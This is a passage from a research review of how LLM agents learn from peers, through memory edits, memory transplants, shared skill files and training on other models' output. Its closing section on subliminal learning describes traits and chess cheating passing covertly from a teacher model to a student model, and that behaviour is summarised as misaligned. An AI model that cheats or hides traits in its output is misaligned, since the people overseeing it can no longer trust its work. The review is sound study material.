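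Jha and colleagues tried to fix both faults. In one version, they reserved half the tokens for the pull, which raised the share of rounds with a completed pull by 19.5 percentage points for Qwen's agents with peers. In another, they blocked observation on a random 15% of turns and required the agent to pull an arm it had not yet encountered. GPT-OSS's populations then used a wider range of arms. They made the same changes for solo agents, and neither gave agents with peers a reliable advantage over solo agents. The second change raised earnings per round for Ministral's solo agents by 1.03, but for its agents with peers by only 0.33.

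Agents that explored less did not always earn less. In another version, agents could discover unlimited new arms, and all three models discovered fewer of them independently when they had peers. But GPT-OSS earned 0.82 more per round with peers, with a standard error of 0.47. This possible benefit almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds. A population that explores little may do well for 100 rounds and still be poorly prepared for a change.

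### Skill files that agents copy and revise

Agents can't improve the arms of a bandit, but in their main experiment Jha and colleagues gave agents skill files that they could revise, copy and pass on. Each population had five agents on the same model, and each condition had six populations that ran for 49 rounds. All agents trained on the same 100 IFBench examples and were tested on 200 others.

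| Result | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Social advantage at equal tokens, in points | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Difference averaged over the run, in points | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Difference at the end, in points | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Rounds in which agents with peers observed one | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Lines of descent at the end, with peers | 1 | 2.33 |
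| Lines of descent at the end, alone | 4.83 | 5 |

Neither advantage at equal tokens is statistically significant. With six populations, the standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.8 to +1.0 points for GPT-OSS and −1.2 to +3.2 for GLM. The GPT-OSS result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the GLM result doesn't rule out an advantage of three points, about half of what single agents gained by revising their own files.

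Access to peers did change how the populations learned. GLM's agents reached good skills somewhat sooner with peers, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's agents copied often and used about a third fewer tokens while learning than they did alone. Part of that saving comes from the experiment's design, which tests every newly revised file on all 100 training examples but supplies a copied file with its score. In Jha and colleagues' terms, GPT-OSS learned more efficiently with peers but not more effectively.

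GLM's agents did most of their copying early, so the researchers tested whether early copying explained their faster start. They made each agent observe a peer exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM finished 2.4 points higher with the observations spread out, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. A likely reason is that peers had little worth copying at first. With early observation, 79% of the files that agents copied differed from the shared starting file, compared with 96% when the observations were spread out. Agents with spread-out observations also finished 3.0 points above solo agents (standard error 1.1), but the two groups were compared after the same number of rounds, not the same number of tokens.

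Simple programs also did well when they, rather than the models, chose whether to revise or copy. One applied the upper confidence bound rule, and another chose at random. Both used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than a program that always searched alone, and their final accuracy was within about one point of that program's. At equal tokens, random choice gave GLM an advantage of 1.56 ± 0.36 points, which was significant before correction for multiple comparisons. The models may therefore be worse at deciding when to copy than at using what they copy.

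Jha and colleagues traced the ancestry of the files in use at the end to see whether agents had built on each other's work. With GPT-OSS, 83% of these files had a history in which one agent revised a file, another copied it and an agent then revised it again, compared with 57% with GLM. However, copying did not produce longer chains of revisions. GPT-OSS's final files had gone through an average of 3.50 revisions in populations with peers and 3.67 in solo populations, and GLM's figures were similarly close.

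Copying did change where the files came from. The researchers count all files descended from the same first revision of the starting file as one line. At the end of the GPT-OSS runs with peers, all five agents were using files from one line. Only one agent could have made that line's first revision, so the other four were using files that began with a peer's work. Agents had copied these files into their own libraries and could use them in later rounds without observing the peer again, which fits Dube and colleagues' definition of learning.

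The equal scores are compatible with that conclusion. Suppose a solo agent develops a skill that solves 70% of new tasks, while an agent with peers drops its own search and copies a different skill that also solves 70%. Their scores are equal, although the second agent learned its skill from a peer. The social advantage measures whether a population does better with peers than without them, after any loss of private search, and not how much the agents took from one another.

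Peers in the experiment also had less to offer than they might have elsewhere, because all the agents in a population used the same model and trained on the same examples. Copying a peer saved an agent a search but gave it no new data. Agents with different tools, or with experience of different tasks, might have more to gain from each other. The order of the peers may also have mattered, because the software never varied it and both models favoured peers near the top of the list.

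### Agents that improve in teams

Larger gains appear in systems designed for sharing. *Group-Evolving Agents* reports that a system whose agents share experience as they improve solved 71.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.7% for leading self-improvement methods. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. But the other methods may differ from the group system in more than sharing. Running the same system with sharing switched off would be a closer comparison with agents working alone.

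Hwang and colleagues come closer to testing an agent after its peers have gone. Their teams of agents worked on web searches, large codebases and documents. After each batch of tasks, the agents updated their own instructions or memory, wrote notes about their teammates and proposed changes to the team's roles and shared rules. Some teams mixed a stronger model with weaker ones, and the researchers varied how members shared information and who made decisions.

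In one mixed team that worked on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, the chair could pass to whichever member had scored highest. The stronger model took over as chair and then worked almost alone, starting an average of 1.38 agents per session, including itself. It answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for the same model after the same kind of improvement without teammates. On LoCoBench, which tests understanding of large codebases, a team of equally strong agents left all the work to its planner. The planner scored 87.2%, compared with 74.4% for an agent that had improved alone.

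The teammates did little or nothing in these final tests, so their help during the tests cannot explain most of the difference. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the leading agent had learned from its teammates. In the GAIA team, two of its four proposed skill documents passed a test on separate problems, while none of the solo agent's four did. On LoCoBench, each agent had two of four accepted, and the planner's advantage seems to come more from a workflow the team had written into its shared rules. The agent kept those rules after its teammates dropped out, but the experiment does not show whether their content came from the teammates' experience or the planner could have written them alone.

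The comparison also does not control for the number of model calls. Before any improvement, the GAIA team made about 47 calls per session, while the strong agent alone made 23. An agent in the team therefore had more activity to learn from, and a solo agent given the same number of calls might have narrowed the gap.

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the best arrangement with peer interaction beat improvement without interaction in 24 of 27 comparisons. But for each comparison they took the best result from three arrangements (collaboration, conformity and competition). If all three were only as good as the version without interaction, the best of them would still come out ahead by chance three times in four, or in about 20 of the 27 comparisons. They also ran the improvement process only once per condition. Their error bars come from testing the same finished team three times, so it is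 unknown how much the 25-point difference on GAIA would change if the team and the solo agent each repeated the process from the start.

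## Experiments that change or exchange agents' memory

Comparing agents that have peers with agents that work alone can show that contact made a difference, but not where the agents store what they gained. If a past interaction affects an agent through its stored memory, changing that memory should change the effect.

| Change to the memory | Expected result if the memory holds the effect | Main difficulty |
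|---|---|---|
| Wipe it | The effect disappears | The agent loses other useful notes too |
| Shuffle records among peers or tasks | The agent acts on the wrong associations | Some records may land in a suitable place by chance |
| Edit one entry | Only behaviour that depends on that entry changes | The same information may survive elsewhere |
| Transplant it to another agent | The recipient behaves more like the donor | Everything else in the memory moves with it |

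Wiping an agent's memory tests whether the retained effect depends on that memory, while transplanting the memory into another agent tests whether it is enough to produce the effect. The results can differ because a transplant could fail even though the donor depended on the memory. For example, a note that reads "run the repair script" is useless to an agent without the script. A wipe can instead overstate the peers' influence, because an agent without any notes may do badly for reasons unrelated to its peers. A fairer comparison is with an agent that has lost an unrelated passage of similar length.

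*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a targeted edit, although its agents had no peers. Each agent controlled a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour the software discarded the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's files, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Twelve of the thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents recorded a way to combine jumping with moving. The other never got onto a raised platform.

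That pattern could appear even if the notes didn't help, because an agent that has already managed to climb will write about climbing. The researchers therefore deleted entries from memory files. Deleting a technique lowered performance on the task that required it, and deleting a false belief improved performance. The loss was selective, so it is unlikely that the edit simply disrupted the agent.

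An edit must also reach every copy of the information, since a lesson in an agent's files may survive in a summary or a script after someone deletes the original note. *Who Convinced Whom?* shows a similar problem inside a single context window. It blocked the attention links through which a model reads a peer's message, and compared this with deleting the message. A complete block removed all of the measured influence in two models that use attention throughout, but a substantial part remained in a hybrid model, which also carries information forward by other means.

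### Exchanging memories and personas

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, exchanged memories between agents in a simulated society of fifty, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The agents had no assigned goal and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. Each had a fixed persona prompt, similar to an identity file, and a memory that it wrote for itself. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions. They archived every agent's persona, memory and conversation history at eleven points over 65 hours, so they could test copies of the agents without disturbing the originals.

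The exchanges used a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Two kinds of hybrid were built from archived states. One had an ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memory, and the other had the authoritarian persona and an ordinary agent's memory. This was repeated with twenty ordinary agents.

Each copy completed 40 tasks, which produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The researchers standardised the measures, treated each copy as a point in 105-dimensional space, and calculated its distance from the centre of the ordinary population. They scaled the distances so that the centre is 0 and the authoritarian agent's farthest checkpoint is 1.

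| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues summarise this by saying that both kinds of transplant moved recipients about 60% of the way toward the donor, which is roughly the result on the raw scale. Measured from the ordinary agents' average distance, the authoritarian memory moved its recipients (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187), or 59% of the way, and the authoritarian persona moved them 53%. The memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference between the two transplants was only 0.037 (90% interval 0.011 to 0.063).

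The result held for many recipients, but all twenty pairs had the same donor, and the researchers acknowledge that another donor might have a persona that outweighs its memory. This donor was also extreme, averaging about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population, so its notes were probably unusually distinctive.

A hybrid's distance from the ordinary agents does not show that it resembles the donor, because a hybrid that gave confused answers could also be far from them. A two-dimensional projection of the results places the hybrids between the two groups, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but directly measuring each hybrid's distance from the donor would provide stronger evidence.

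The result shows that stored text alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal while its persona and weights stay the same. It also qualifies the finding by Wilson and colleagues that an agent's identity file shapes much of what it writes, because accumulated memory may matter about as much.

### What the donor's memory contains

A transplanted memory contains what the donor agent chose to record, in its own words. An authoritarian agent will tend to remember a conversation in terms of discipline or disobedience, and a model that reads those notes may adopt their tone. The recipient would then resemble the donor even if the donor had learned nothing from its peers. The transplants therefore show that memory affects behaviour, but not that one agent's messages changed another's memory in a way that affected its behaviour.

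The ten repeated worlds offer a way to separate the two. Copies of the same agent began each run with the same persona and an empty memory, so their memories differ because of what happened to them and because of random sampling. Exchanging memories between two copies would hold the persona constant. If the recipient then acted on something the donor had learned only from its peers, the donor's persona could not explain the action. A further comparison could use memories from copies that had run without peers.

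An agent's choice of company depends partly on its starting persona. Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as a sustained pair if they were in contact in at least seven consecutive hours. In the main experiment, 23 pairs formed in four or more of the ten worlds. About 12 would have done so if each agent had kept the same number of partners but they had been chosen at random. Some of the social history in an agent's memory can therefore be predicted before the agent meets anyone. This may depend on the model, since no pair formed in four or more of ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout.

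### Exchanges in a running world

The tests so far took place outside the simulated society. To see how a transplant affected ordinary activity, the researchers restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state and ran it for another 24 hours. In this test they exchanged the agents' conversation histories along with their memory stores.

| Memory and conversation history | Persona | Actions on the platforms | Messages sent |
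|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 0 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the restart, and the ordinary agent fell silent too when given its memory and history. In all 45 turns, the text the ordinary agent wrote before its decision resembled the authoritarian agent's more than its own. Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behaviour followed the transplanted state and that the persona did not redirect it. But with the ordinary agent's state, the agent took 4 actions under the authoritarian persona and 49 under the ordinary one, so the persona may still have affected how much the agent did. Each row comes from a single run.

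This test also can't separate the effect of persistent memory from that of context. A model that reads a long conversation in which it repeatedly did nothing is likely to keep doing nothing, even if its memory store is empty. To find out which mattered, the researchers would have to move the memory store alone, the conversation history alone, and both together. The earlier battery exchanged the memory store alone, but it measured answers to tasks, not activity in the society.

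A second exchange involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who each had a different regular partner. The agent that kept Jacquelynn's persona but received Leonard's memory and history sent 1,148 directed messages, compared with 53 in the unchanged run. It sent 37% of them to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's, who had previously received all of Jacquelynn's directed messages. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged run. After the exchange, she stopped writing to that account and sent 30 messages to the one that now had his memory and history.

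Nobody had edited Mary's memory, but her behaviour changed because the agents around her behaved differently. She may only have been answering whoever wrote to her. Editing one agent can therefore change how its neighbours behave, so the neighbours cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group in a live test.

The researchers also averaged the results over six transplants, two of which exchanged only persona prompts. They scored each agent on a scale from 0 (it behaved as it had in its own unchanged continuation) to 1 (it behaved like the donor). On the choice between private messages and public posts, agents with a new memory and history scored 0.93 and those with a new persona scored 0.13. Both groups scored 0.54 on the number of actions. Memory and history may therefore affect how and with whom an agent communicates more than they affect how active it is. The averages are rough because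 the six transplants involved only two pairs of agents.

### Saved, empty and shuffled records of peers

Chu and colleagues had more control over the memory in PeerMem, their system for choosing which peer each agent consults, because that memory contained only numbers.

The system uses an algorithm called LinUCB, which keeps a 9 × 9 table A and a list b of nine numbers for every pair of reader and peer. A list x of nine further numbers describes the current situation, including how much the two agents' answers differ and how useful the peer has been so far. In LinUCB's standard form, with the settings that the researchers used, the algorithm picks the peer with the highest value of

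θ·x + √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where θ = A⁻¹b

The term θ·x is the predicted reward, and the square-root term is larger for peers on which the algorithm has little data. In an empty memory, A is the identity matrix and b is all zeros, so the predicted reward is zero for every peer and the choice depends only on uncertainty. Resetting A and b therefore erases the memory completely, with no copy left in another file.

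After the reader revises its answer, the algorithm receives a reward

r = ½ × [(new score − old score) + new score]

When a reader's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its peer receives a reward of 0.6, and when the score stays at 0.8, the peer receives 0.4. The formula rewards keeping a good answer as well as improving a poor one. Most agents in ordinary use could not receive this reward, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

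The researchers measured the quality of each choice by its regret, which is the average reward of the best peer for that reader minus the average reward of the peer the reader consulted. Each run contained 720 choices (six agents, 40 questions and three rounds).

| Total regret per run | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 73.5 | 32.4 |
| Empty records | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| Shuffled records | 53.3 | 26.7 |
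| Saved records | 49.4 | 25.5 |

Starting with saved records instead of empty ones reduced regret by 7.4% with Qwen and 6.0% with Gemma, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Shuffling the records removed the whole advantage with Qwen, but its effect with Gemma was uncertain. Most of the improvement over random choice came from learning during the run, which the algorithm could do even when it started with empty records.

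Regret is limited as a measure because the researchers calculated the peers' average rewards after the run, from the same interactions they were judging. It can be used to identify which choices looked best in hindsight, but not to determine how an unchosen peer would have helped on a particular question.

The final answers may not have measurably improved because saved records led readers to better answers only slightly more often, and readers often failed to recognise them. With Qwen, the records raised the share of consultations in which the peer had a better answer than the reader from 18.7% to 20.9%. When the two had disagreed, readers ended up with the peer's answer only about a quarter of the time. If they adopted the additional better answers at that rate, fewer than one consultation in a hundred would have changed.

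In a further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers moved the evidence to agents that had previously held irrelevant passages, so the saved records described the wrong agents, as shuffled records would. Answers scored 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale with saved records than with empty ones, and agents chose to reread their own answers more often. When roles stayed the same, the difference was only 0.1 points. The planned comparison between these two differences gave an interval from −3.5 to +0.7, which includes zero, so the outdated records may have done no harm.

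### Longer histories and cooperation

A record of a peer's past behavior can also affect whether an agent cooperates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Memory Curse* using four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains from exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Two or three agents running on the same model played for up to 500 rounds. Before each decision, the software showed the agent everyone's moves from the last 0 to 80 rounds.

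Cooperation declined as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of decisions when it could see two rounds and in 9.5% when it could see 80. Some declines were much smaller. Mistral-7B's cooperation declined in every game, but in the Trust Game it fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

Most models cooperated rarely with no history at all, and the best results usually came with five rounds of history or fewer. A few rounds allow an agent to return a favour, but a long record also preserves old betrayals, and each retaliation adds another one to the text. The researchers suggest that models come to continue this pattern.

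To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues gave agents in the Trust Game an 80-round record in which only the two most recent rounds were real. The other 78 were invented and showed mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, but less when more of the real history remained. The length of the record therefore cannot explain the decline in cooperation in this game. The researchers did not repeat the test in the other three games.

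The replacement changed the agent's own past moves as well as its peer's. An agent that cooperates after reading the new record may trust the peer, or it may be continuing what it takes to be its own habit. Changing only the peer's moves in one version and only the agent's in another would show which part of the record affects the agent's choice.

In another test, agents that saw a record of 80 rounds played against agents that saw only two. The agents with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points in the Trust Game with Llama-4-Scout-17B. When all agents receive longer records at once, each also faces less cooperative partners, so the effect of its own record is hard to isolate. Comparing two players in the same game helps separate these effects.

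The same record can also have different effects on models with different weights. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from one game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rate rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games. They interpret this as a change in how the model reasons about its history. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may instead have learned to cooperate regardless of the record.

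Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found an even larger difference between models. They placed 100 agents in a two-dimensional space, where each could move and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. The prompt contained up to three past interactions with each neighbour. The cooperation rates in the table are averages over ten trials of 500 steps.

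| Past interactions in the prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 28% |
| 1 | 26% | 56% |
| 2 | 14% | 63% |
| 3 | 8% | 77% |

The Gemma results are provisional, because a revised version of the paper omits them pending further validation. If they hold up, the same kind of record makes one model defect and another cooperate. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made Gemini more cautious, but the two models also differ in size and training data, and the Gemma model was compressed.

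The agents' stated reasons fit the difference. When referring to the past, Gemini's agents used more negative language as the record grew, and Gemma's agents used less. Both trends appeared within the first 30 steps, before the population settled into a stable pattern. However, the stated reasons may not be what caused the decisions.

Gemini cooperated at a high rate without memory, while Liu and colleagues found low cooperation without history, but the two conditions differ, so the results may not conflict. In the spatial game, an agent without memory could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is similar to seeing the last round. Gemini's cooperation fell most when the software added a single past interaction, together with the payoff the agent had received.

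In both studies, the software automatically put the record in the prompt at every decision, so no agent had to choose what to keep. The results therefore concern in-context conditioning. They still matter for stored memory, because a saved history of a peer's conduct would reach the model as the same kind of text. An agent could accurately remember what its peers did and become worse at working with them.

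### Clones that talked and clones that worked alone

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) comes closest to combining contact between agents with a later test. The eight agents in each group shared the same model, system prompt and settings, and differed only in their private briefs. Over 30 rounds, they discussed how to divide a budget, either for a community grant or for a worker-retraining programme. Before and after the discussion, they answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets.

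For each agent, the researchers added up the absolute changes in five personality scores:

drift = Σ |score after − score before|

Agents that had talked drifted more than agents that had received the same briefs but had not interacted. The difference was 0.917 in one scenario and 0.912 in the other, or about 0.18 points per score. It was statistically significant in both scenarios, with groups rather than individual agents as the unit of analysis. The measure ignores the direction of drift, so it can increase without the agents becoming more alike.

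Zheng and colleagues also ran a more informative control, in which agents worked alone. These agents made as many model calls as those that talked, but used them to reason privately about the budget. In the two scenarios, they drifted by 0.688 and 0.713 more than agents given only briefs, so producing text without a partner accounted for about three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction. The remaining differences between talking and working alone were 0.230 and 0.200, and both intervals included zero.

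This result suggests that when studies compare agents before and after a conversation, much of the change they find may come from the agents' own output, which accumulates in their context and memory. It doesn't rule out a modest effect of peers, because the solo condition had only five runs per scenario.

The researchers did vary the form of the memory in a small test with three runs per condition. They switched off the module that extracted structured notes and supplied verbatim excerpts from the conversations instead. Agents that interacted still drifted more than agents without briefs or interaction. But the agents still had a record of the conversation, so the test could not show whether the drift depended on having one. If the drift had disappeared when the memory was blank, that would have shown that the change was in the record.

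### The experiment still needed

No published study appears to have exposed agents to a peer, removed the peer's message, and then compared how the agents do on new tasks with intact, blanked and peer-edited memory. Methods for each step already exist, so the experiment seems feasible.

An experiment could use the example of the damaged files. Suppose that two arbitrary settings, K7 and Q2, both repair a new type of file, and that the model's training favours neither. A peer recommends K7 to some agents, while control agents receive a message of the same length and form that doesn't mention a setting. All agents may write to memory. The experimenter then ends the session and deletes the message from every shared record. Finally, the experimenter gives each agent a file it hasn't seen before and records the first setting the agent tries, before any feedback arrives.

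| Memory at the test (invented example) | Choice if only the peer's note holds the effect | Choice if the agent also recorded its own use of K7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | K7 | K7 |
| Blank | No preference | No preference |
| Peer's note deleted | No preference | K7 |
| Unrelated note of equal length deleted | K7 | K7 |
| Peer's note changed from K7 to Q2 | Q2 | Either |

Changing the note to Q2 is the most informative edit. Deleting the note might lower performance merely by disrupting the memory, but disruption would not make agents switch to a particular alternative. If the agents follow the altered note, they must be using its content. The same agents should also do unrelated tasks, which none of the edits should affect.

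Finding the peer's contribution in the files may be difficult, because an agent can paraphrase a tip or merge it with a lesson of its own. An arbitrary name such as K7 is easy to search for. The experimenter could also compare the files of exposed and unexposed copies of an agent, using several copies of each to avoid mistaking random differences in wording for the peer's influence. Labels that record where each passage came from, like those in OpenClaw, would help identify direct quotations but may miss conclusions the agent drew from them.

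A transplant could follow, using two groups of agents that never met the peer. One group would receive memories from exposed donors, and the other from donors that saw the control message. Both sets of donors should have the same persona, so that their general style is the same. Any difference in how often the recipients choose K7 would then come from what the exposed donors had kept.

Smaller effects require more agents to detect. If 70% of agents with intact memory choose K7 and only 20% do so after a wipe, about a dozen independent agents per condition would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points around 50% would require nearly 400 per condition. Agents that talk to each other during the exposure are not independent, so each group would count as one observation.

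## Experiments that train models beside or on other agents

Someone who counts only changes in the weights as learning could set aside every experiment on stored notes, but not one in which another agent's behaviour changes the weights. Such a change requires further training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error in predicting a text. For each token, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. One update is

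new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

The gradient points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a miniature model has a single weight w and recommends setting K7 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and setting Q2 otherwise. With w = 0 it has no preference. If the training text is a peer's message that recommends K7, each update adds η(1 − p) to w, where η is the learning rate. With η = 1, three updates raise the probability of K7 from 50% to 62%, 71% and then 76%. If the experimenter then deletes the message and wipes the agent's files, the model will still favour K7 because w is still 1.17. A real model uses the same billions of weights for all its answers, so training on one text can also change its answers on other subjects.

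### Agents trained beside experts

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In a common form of the update, each action counts in proportion to the reward that follows it, so if a learner watches an expert but earns nothing, its weights don't change. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) describes a way around this problem. Its agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they had to visit three identical-looking goals in a grid in a hidden order. They gained 1 point for a correct goal and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. Experts worked in the same grid for their own rewards and had no incentive to teach. Novices could see them only at close range, but every agent's colour changed from red to blue as it collected rewards, which made successful agents easy to recognise.

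With ordinary training, whether or not experts were present, novices learned to stop after the first goal, which always gave a point. The researchers then also trained novices to predict what they would see next. When an expert makes an unfamiliar move, this prediction is wrong, and correcting the error changes the novice's weights even if the novice earns nothing. Most novices trained this way came to outscore the experts, though some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, and then followed it.

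The researchers repeatedly tested one of these novices alone during its training. At first it could solve the task by itself. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with experts was still rising, but its score when alone had dropped because it no longer explored without an expert to follow. Training had permanently changed its weights, but much of what it had learned was useful only when an expert was present.

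The researchers then returned to the version of the agent from about 500,000 episodes and continued its training with experts present only a quarter of the time. It could still work alone, scored higher alone than agents that had never met an expert, and could still follow experts when they were present. Its weights had therefore retained an effect of the earlier training. However, this result comes from a single agent, and the agents that agent beat were weak, since they had never got past the first goal. Ndousse and colleagues also produced skilled agents by starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it, so agents may be able to acquire the skill without an expert.

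### Learning over several generations

Later work, such as the 2023 navigation agents that Hillier and colleagues describe, made the expert's withdrawal a planned part of training. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to test whether each generation of agents could build on the one before. Each learner shared its world with the best agent of the previous generation. The chance of seeing this predecessor fell steadily from 1 to 0, so every learner finished training alone. The tasks were to discover a sequence of digits, visit goals in a hidden order, and find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden.

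The researchers built one version in which agents learned in context and another in which they learned in their weights. Instead of text in a context window, these agents had an internal state, a set of numbers that the network updates after each observation.

| | In context | In weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Internal state | Weights |
| One generation | An episode of several attempts | A full training run |
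| Starting point | Weights already trained to learn from others | Random weights |
| What agents learn | A new sequence or map in each test | One sequence or map, fixed throughout training |

In both versions, the generations usually did better than a single agent with as much experience as all of them combined. When agents learned in their weights, the second generation on the digit task already beat a single agent trained for five times as long. On the route task, the third generation was the first to do so, and later generations improved little.

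Part of this lead arose because the single agent settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Resetting the last two layers of its network during training helped, though combining resets with generations worked better than either alone. The researchers' program also chose the best member of each generation as the next demonstrator, an advantage the single agent lacked, and the experience budget seems to count only one agent per generation.

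The version that learned in context still depended on the weights, because earlier training, with an expert that made deliberate errors, had taught the agents how to learn from others. On the digit task, agents trained beside a very accurate expert improved less over the generations, apparently because they relied on it and explored too little. The experiments don't show which version is better, because the in-context version had to adapt to new problems while the other practised a fixed problem.

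Researchers have since compared the two routes in language models by supplying the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models could often apply information more flexibly when it was in the context. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that fine-tuning did better on test cases like the examples, while the two methods did equally well on cases unlike them. Putting a peer's lesson into the weights makes it last longer, but these results suggest that it does not necessarily make the lesson more widely useful. This counts against the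 view of Xu and colleagues that an internalised lesson applies more broadly than a written one.

### From agents' posts to a later model

Deployed agents seldom learn from their peers in this direct way because their weights normally stay fixed. Peers can also influence an agent's weights more slowly, through public text. An agent publishes a post, a web crawler copies it, a developer includes the copy in a training set, and a later model learns to predict it. If an owner then switches an agent to that model, the agent keeps its files but runs on weights shaped partly by its peers' posts.

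*The Moltbook Files* simulated the training step of this route. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and, separately, on the same number of posts from Reddit, where people write most of the text. They tried three amounts of training, ranging from one to three passes through the posts. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. To measure alignment, they had another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rate answers to open questions from 1 to 100 for how well they fit human values.

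| Amount of training | TruthfulQA, Moltbook | TruthfulQA, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 ± 3.7 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 ± 3.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 ± 15.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 ± 6.6 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Truthfulness also fell after training on Reddit posts, so the fall more likely comes from something the two sets of posts share than from agents having written one of them. The researchers attribute it to social media text in general, but they did not train on any other kind of text, so fine-tuning on almost any unedited writing might have had the same effect. The evidence on alignment is weaker. The researchers describe a consistent decline with Moltbook posts, but the average score fell by a large amount only at the medium setting, where the interval is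 wide enough to include the original score.

The experiment also exaggerates how much Moltbook would influence a real model. The researchers counted about 23 million words in the posts, roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3, and a developer would mix them with the rest of the training data. But the site's agents linked to Moltbook itself more than to any other domain, which could lead web crawlers to collect more of it.

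Neither test measured whether the model had learned anything that an agent explained in a post. A researcher could test that by planting an invented method in some posts and later asking the trained model about it. Even a positive result would differ from learning from a peer, because the model was trained on a pooled corpus of posts from 34,905 accounts. The results don't link any change in its behaviour to a particular author.

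### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, for instance, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names owls more often than before.

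Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a partial explanation. The instruction slightly changes the probability of each number the teacher writes. For a possible instruction s, the average error in predicting the teacher's numbers is

L(s) = average of −log p(numbers | request, s)

With unlimited data, L(s) is lowest when s is the instruction in the teacher's context, so in theory one could identify that instruction from the numbers. The student has to reproduce the numbers without the instruction, so its weights must change to make up for the missing text. These changes can also affect its answers about animals.

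The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Hu and colleagues mention more recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects.

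Skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then had it answer requests that did not involve counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3% before training. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher and not from the extra training. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from other teachers.

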